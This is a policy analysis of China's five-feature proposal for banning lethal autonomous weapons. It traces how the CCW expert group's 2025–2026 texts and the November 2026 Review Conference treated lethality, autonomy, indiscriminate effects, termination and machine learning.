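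The usual complaint about China's five features is therefore somewhat incomplete. Requiring them together does narrow the ban, and none of the other proposals makes evolution a condition. But the European and US-led bans are also narrow, and their sponsors rely mainly on conditions for the weapons they don't ban. China's ban is not backed by such conditions. If China kept its five features but agreed that states may use other autonomous weapons only when humans can suspend them and they comply with IHL, its proposal would be stricter than the European one in some respects.

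China and Russia are both concerned about the definition of LAWS. China called it the key to negotiating any practical controls, and Russia complained in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General that the lack of an agreed definition complicates the subject. A state can hold this view sincerely and still find it a convenient reason to wait. Protocol VI instead gives a working description in its second article.

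### Weapons aimed at people

China's distinction between "anti-equipment" and "anti-personnel" autonomous weapons is much the same as one the ICRC draws, but the ICRC wants to ban the anti-personnel weapons. China presented the distinction only as a way to help countries, especially developing ones, understand the technology and to make the discussion "more scientific and accurate".

The ICRC's 2026 working paper proposed prohibiting weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. This ban would not cover a munition programmed to detect the shape of a tank, because that profile represents the vehicle rather than its crew. A munition programmed to detect the shape of a soldier would be illegal even if its operator could call it back. Under China's test, that munition is acceptable if its use complies with IHL.

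On practical grounds, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of legal violations. Soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the law protects them once they are out of the fight. The organisation also expects that police forces might use the weapons and armed groups might acquire them.

Better sensors could weaken the argument about surrender, but they would not answer the ICRC's ethical objection to substituting machine processes for human decisions about life and death. People who think a more discriminating weapon is always an improvement will reject that objection. China's test is consistent with their view on this point, because its ban does not cover any weapon that can distinguish targets.

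China and the ICRC use similar language. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) wrote that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons, only to prevent the use of the "most unacceptable" ones. But it considers far more weapons unacceptable than China does.

### The reception in July 2022

China's paper got rather little debate. In April and June, the group's chair held three informal online meetings on four earlier proposals, but the Chinese, Russian, European and Protocol VI papers arrived only in time for the July session. Boulanin reports that Russia then took up much of that week with points of procedure, sometimes with support from Cuba and India, which left less time for the proposals.

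In Acheson's account of the opening day, only Canada questioned China's paper directly, asking about lethality. Cuba had the same worry about Russia's paper, and Venezuela argued that non-lethal weapons also need regulation because states could use them indiscriminately. Acheson noted that China's paper sorted weapons differently from some other proposals but still counted it among those converging on two tiers.

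*Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, also credits every proposal except Russia's with combining prohibitions and regulations. Those proposals do share that structure, but this is little evidence of support for China's particular test. *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022), by Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons law, reports that delegations were coming to accept that users must understand how a system works and limit where and for how long it operates, and that systems which do not allow such control should be prohibited. A system would not have to kill indiscriminately or evolve to fall under that ban.

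The chair's draft report contained possible measures of this kind, and a few states refused to accept them. According to Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, the final text dropped the details of a possible agreement and only briefly outlined the types of proposals discussed. Boulanin names Russia, Cuba and to some extent India as the critics of the draft, but not China. In November the Convention's parties told the group to "intensify" its consideration of proposals in 2023, without endorsing China's or any other.

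## What the negotiated text kept and what China did

In November 2023 the Convention's parties moved the expert group from comparing proposals to drafting "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Leaving the instrument's nature open let states that want a treaty and states that reject one work on the same document.

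During the second session of 2024, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a draft that delegates called the rolling text, and he kept revising it. By September 2026 the group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on the mandate, according to In den Bosch in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting.

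### The five features in the December 2025 text

China's proposal would ban only weapons that have all five features it lists. The GGE on LAWS treated the same subjects separately in its negotiated text of 18 December 2025. Lethality and autonomy relate to the definition of a LAWS, and indiscriminate effects are a reason to prohibit one. Termination and learning appear only in a list of precautions that states should take with the weapons they keep.

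*Lethality* has the smallest role in the negotiated text. The text contains a *characterisation*, a working description used in place of an agreed definition, and a LAWS still fits it when used only to damage objects or injure people. The text sets no minimum payload, whereas China asks for a "sufficient" one. It is less clear whether the characterisation covers a machine that cannot kill at all, since the word "lethal" is still in the name.

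*Autonomy* means that the system can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. China's feature is much harder to meet, because it requires that no human intervene or have control during the entire task. A loitering munition whose operator watches it and can call it back is not autonomous in China's sense, but it is a LAWS under the December text because it can do the three tasks unaided. The group also stated that a system still counts if a human has set the parameters of its targets, which China had left vague.

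*Indiscriminate killing* is the feature that changed most. Under the December text, states may not use a LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, regardless of whether anyone can switch it off or whether it learns. The text also prohibits using a LAWS if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited, as required by IHL", which could cover a munition that mistakes one tractor in ten for a tank. China's ban does not apply to such a weapon. Under the December text, using it in farmland at harvest time would be hard to defend, though using it in an empty desert might be lawful.

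These prohibitions are close to existing law, and Russia could fairly say that they add little. But they do show which of China's conditions the group found necessary. For example, an indiscriminate weapon does not also have to evolve to be prohibited.

The negotiated text turned *impossibility of termination* into advice that states should ensure that people can deactivate a LAWS in good time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" allows a munition without a radio, as long as it has a timer. China's description of an acceptable system is stricter on this point.

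The negotiated text kept a version of *evolution* but dropped the awkward reference to human expectations. Under the text, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The test is now whether the weapon changed its mission and whether a person approved, so nobody has to decide whose expectations it exceeded. A drone that gets better at recognising tanks may not change its mission parameters, but it would probably fall under a separate recommendation that states review any modification that significantly affects how a LAWS identifies and engages targets.

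The group also kept a general requirement of human involvement, but in softer language than China's "always under human control". Under its text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use of a LAWS complies with international law. States should provide it by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks the system can make by itself. China's 2022 paper lists no such limits.

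The table applies the December text to the five example weapons, with the same assumptions as before.

| Weapon | Is it a LAWS? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | Only as part of a combination that includes a weapon | No restriction if it works alone |
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | Yes | Allowed |
| Loitering munition that its operator can recall | Yes | Allowed |
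| The same munition without a data link | Yes | Allowed, but should have a timer or similar mechanism |
| Learning drone that nobody can stop | Yes | Probably unlawful to use |

Unlike China's proposal, the December text leaves no gap between its categories. The munition without a data link counts as a LAWS, so the recommended measures apply to it.

The learning drone is the hardest case. Its owner could argue that its effects are foreseeable because it has attacked only soldiers so far. That argument seems weak for a machine that nobody can stop and whose abilities grow beyond what its makers expected. Even if it succeeded, the owner would still be ignoring the recommendations on both learning and deactivation. The measures also include restricting a LAWS's targets to "military objects". On a literal reading, states should not aim one at soldiers, though probably not every delegation read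 it that way.

### What changed by September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the last day of its mandate, after the chair had "stopped the clock" and suspended the meeting until 7:30 p.m. The new characterisation, in paragraph 25, describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can together identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by its operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

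The December version had no such words about loss of life. Before the group adopted them, In den Bosch put his understanding of the paragraph on record. According to a United Nations speech-recognition transcript, which may have individual words wrong, he said that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement, and that neither the designer's intent nor the system's primary function matters. The group had considered proposals to include those criteria but did not adopt them.

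On this understanding, a munition that seeks out tanks is a LAWS because it can kill the crew, even if its user only wants to destroy the tank. A machine that can only stun people now seems to fall outside the description, a loophole Canada worried about when it questioned China's paper in 2022. Lethality had almost disappeared from the text by December, but it came back in a form rather close to China's, whoever asked for it.

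In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which appears to exempt some weapons whose users have selected the targets. It refers to a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system selects which members to attack, the system remains a LAWS. A missile sent against a column that an officer has picked out may therefore be exempt, but a munition programmed to search for tanks is not.

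Another change affects the reconnaissance drone. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts that a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not qualify, because the battery can fire without it. The final report requires only that the components operate together. The chair said the new wording means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find the target, another confirm it, and whichever launcher is nearest fire, so nobody can say in advance which machines make up the weapon.

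If Sari is right, an unarmed drone that passes positions to an automatic missile battery could be part of a LAWS, and states might have to include the drone in a legal review. The group has a rule for where a system ends, which China did not have in 2022, but the rule may be too broad to help much.

In den Bosch also removed a paragraph on production, by then number 34, on 3 September. Under the December version, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any LAWS that they cannot use in compliance with IHL, except for training and countermeasures. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. He added that the matter could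 return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

Without paragraph 34, the text is closer to China's April 2018 position, which exempted development and production. It is also closer to the blinding laser protocol, which was China's model in 2022, although that protocol prohibits transfers.

The provision on learning seems to have been kept as paragraph 36D. Türkiye stated for the record that this paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. It made several other reservations before joining the consensus. It said that the references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Other governments supported the same report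 because they want a binding instrument, which suggests that the text leaves much room for interpretation.

Several participants thought that the last week had weakened the report. Two diplomatic sources told the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria did not name the delegations, and the chair did not say who had objected to paragraph 34, so blaming the United States or Russia for its deletion would be a guess. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

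The two-tier idea fared better than China's version of it. On 3 September Switzerland said it would judge the draft partly by whether it kept clear prohibitions on some systems and effective regulation of others. Switzerland thought, on a preliminary reading, that it did. A week later Austria, which wants far stricter rules than China, used China's vocabulary when it called for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable".

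### China's conduct after 2022

China did little in public to defend its five-feature test while the group was drafting a different text. UNODA lists no working papers from China for the group's 2026 sessions. The five it lists came from Egypt, Türkiye, the ICRC, the chair and a non-governmental organisation.

China may not have abandoned the test. According to Mako, it still held to all five features in 2025, and a government can stand by an old proposal without restating it. But if China wanted the group to adopt its classification, it would have had good reason to put it in writing again in 2026, when the group was settling the final wording.

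China has also been less eager to negotiate than many other states. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the rolling text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin. By the time the group finished a year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states in support. A month after Brazil's statement, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still waiting for conditions to be "mature", a requirement that a state can always say has not been met.

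Still, China let the final report pass, although the consensus rule allowed it to block a text that splits up its test. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, China also helped pay for ten delegates to attend the last session through the Convention's sponsorship programme, a small sign that it values the forum.

The following week, at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, China welcomed the report and thanked the chair in a statement of only a few sentences. According to the English transcript, it said it supports the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and expected the parties to reach a "mutually acceptable mandate for next step work". China did not mention acceptable or unacceptable weapons, and unlike Austria, which had spoken minutes earlier, it did not ask for negotiations on a protocol.

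China committed itself to very little by welcoming the report. Russia welcomed it at the same meeting, but then said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. The United Kingdom was warmer but spoke only of a mandate that builds on the results. China's statement is compatible with either position. A "mutually acceptable" mandate must also be acceptable to Russia and the United States.

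The report was probably easy for China to accept. It creates no legal obligations by itself, and its prohibitions follow IHL, which China already says it respects. Most of the demanding parts are recommendations, which suits China because it wanted each country to choose its own measures for acceptable systems. China's consent therefore doesn't show that it came to agree with the group's approach.

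### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group had recommended to the Seventh Review Conference that the parties endorse the group's set of elements and decide by consensus how its work should continue. The conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026, and the main argument was over whether the next mandate would be to negotiate. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are parties to the Convention, they make up a large majority of its 128 parties, but a majority is not enough to adopt a decision there.

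The parties agreed on two more years of talks instead. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The agreement does not settle whether any future measures will be legally binding, a question the 2023 mandate had also postponed.

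The Guardian reported that China supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one. This fits what China had said since 2016, and it puts China nearer to the campaigners than to the other two military powers on legal form. It is weaker evidence about how many weapons China would give up, because a protocol might ban only weapons with all five features. China also took little risk in being open to a protocol while Russia was refusing one. If Russia had given way, China would have had to say what it wanted the protocol to prohibit.

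The new mandate runs from 2027 into 2028. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation "will not solve any outstanding issues", and much of the final report is open to renewed argument. Paragraph 25C states that the characterisation is without prejudice to future understandings, and nothing in the report prevents China from proposing its five features again in 2027.
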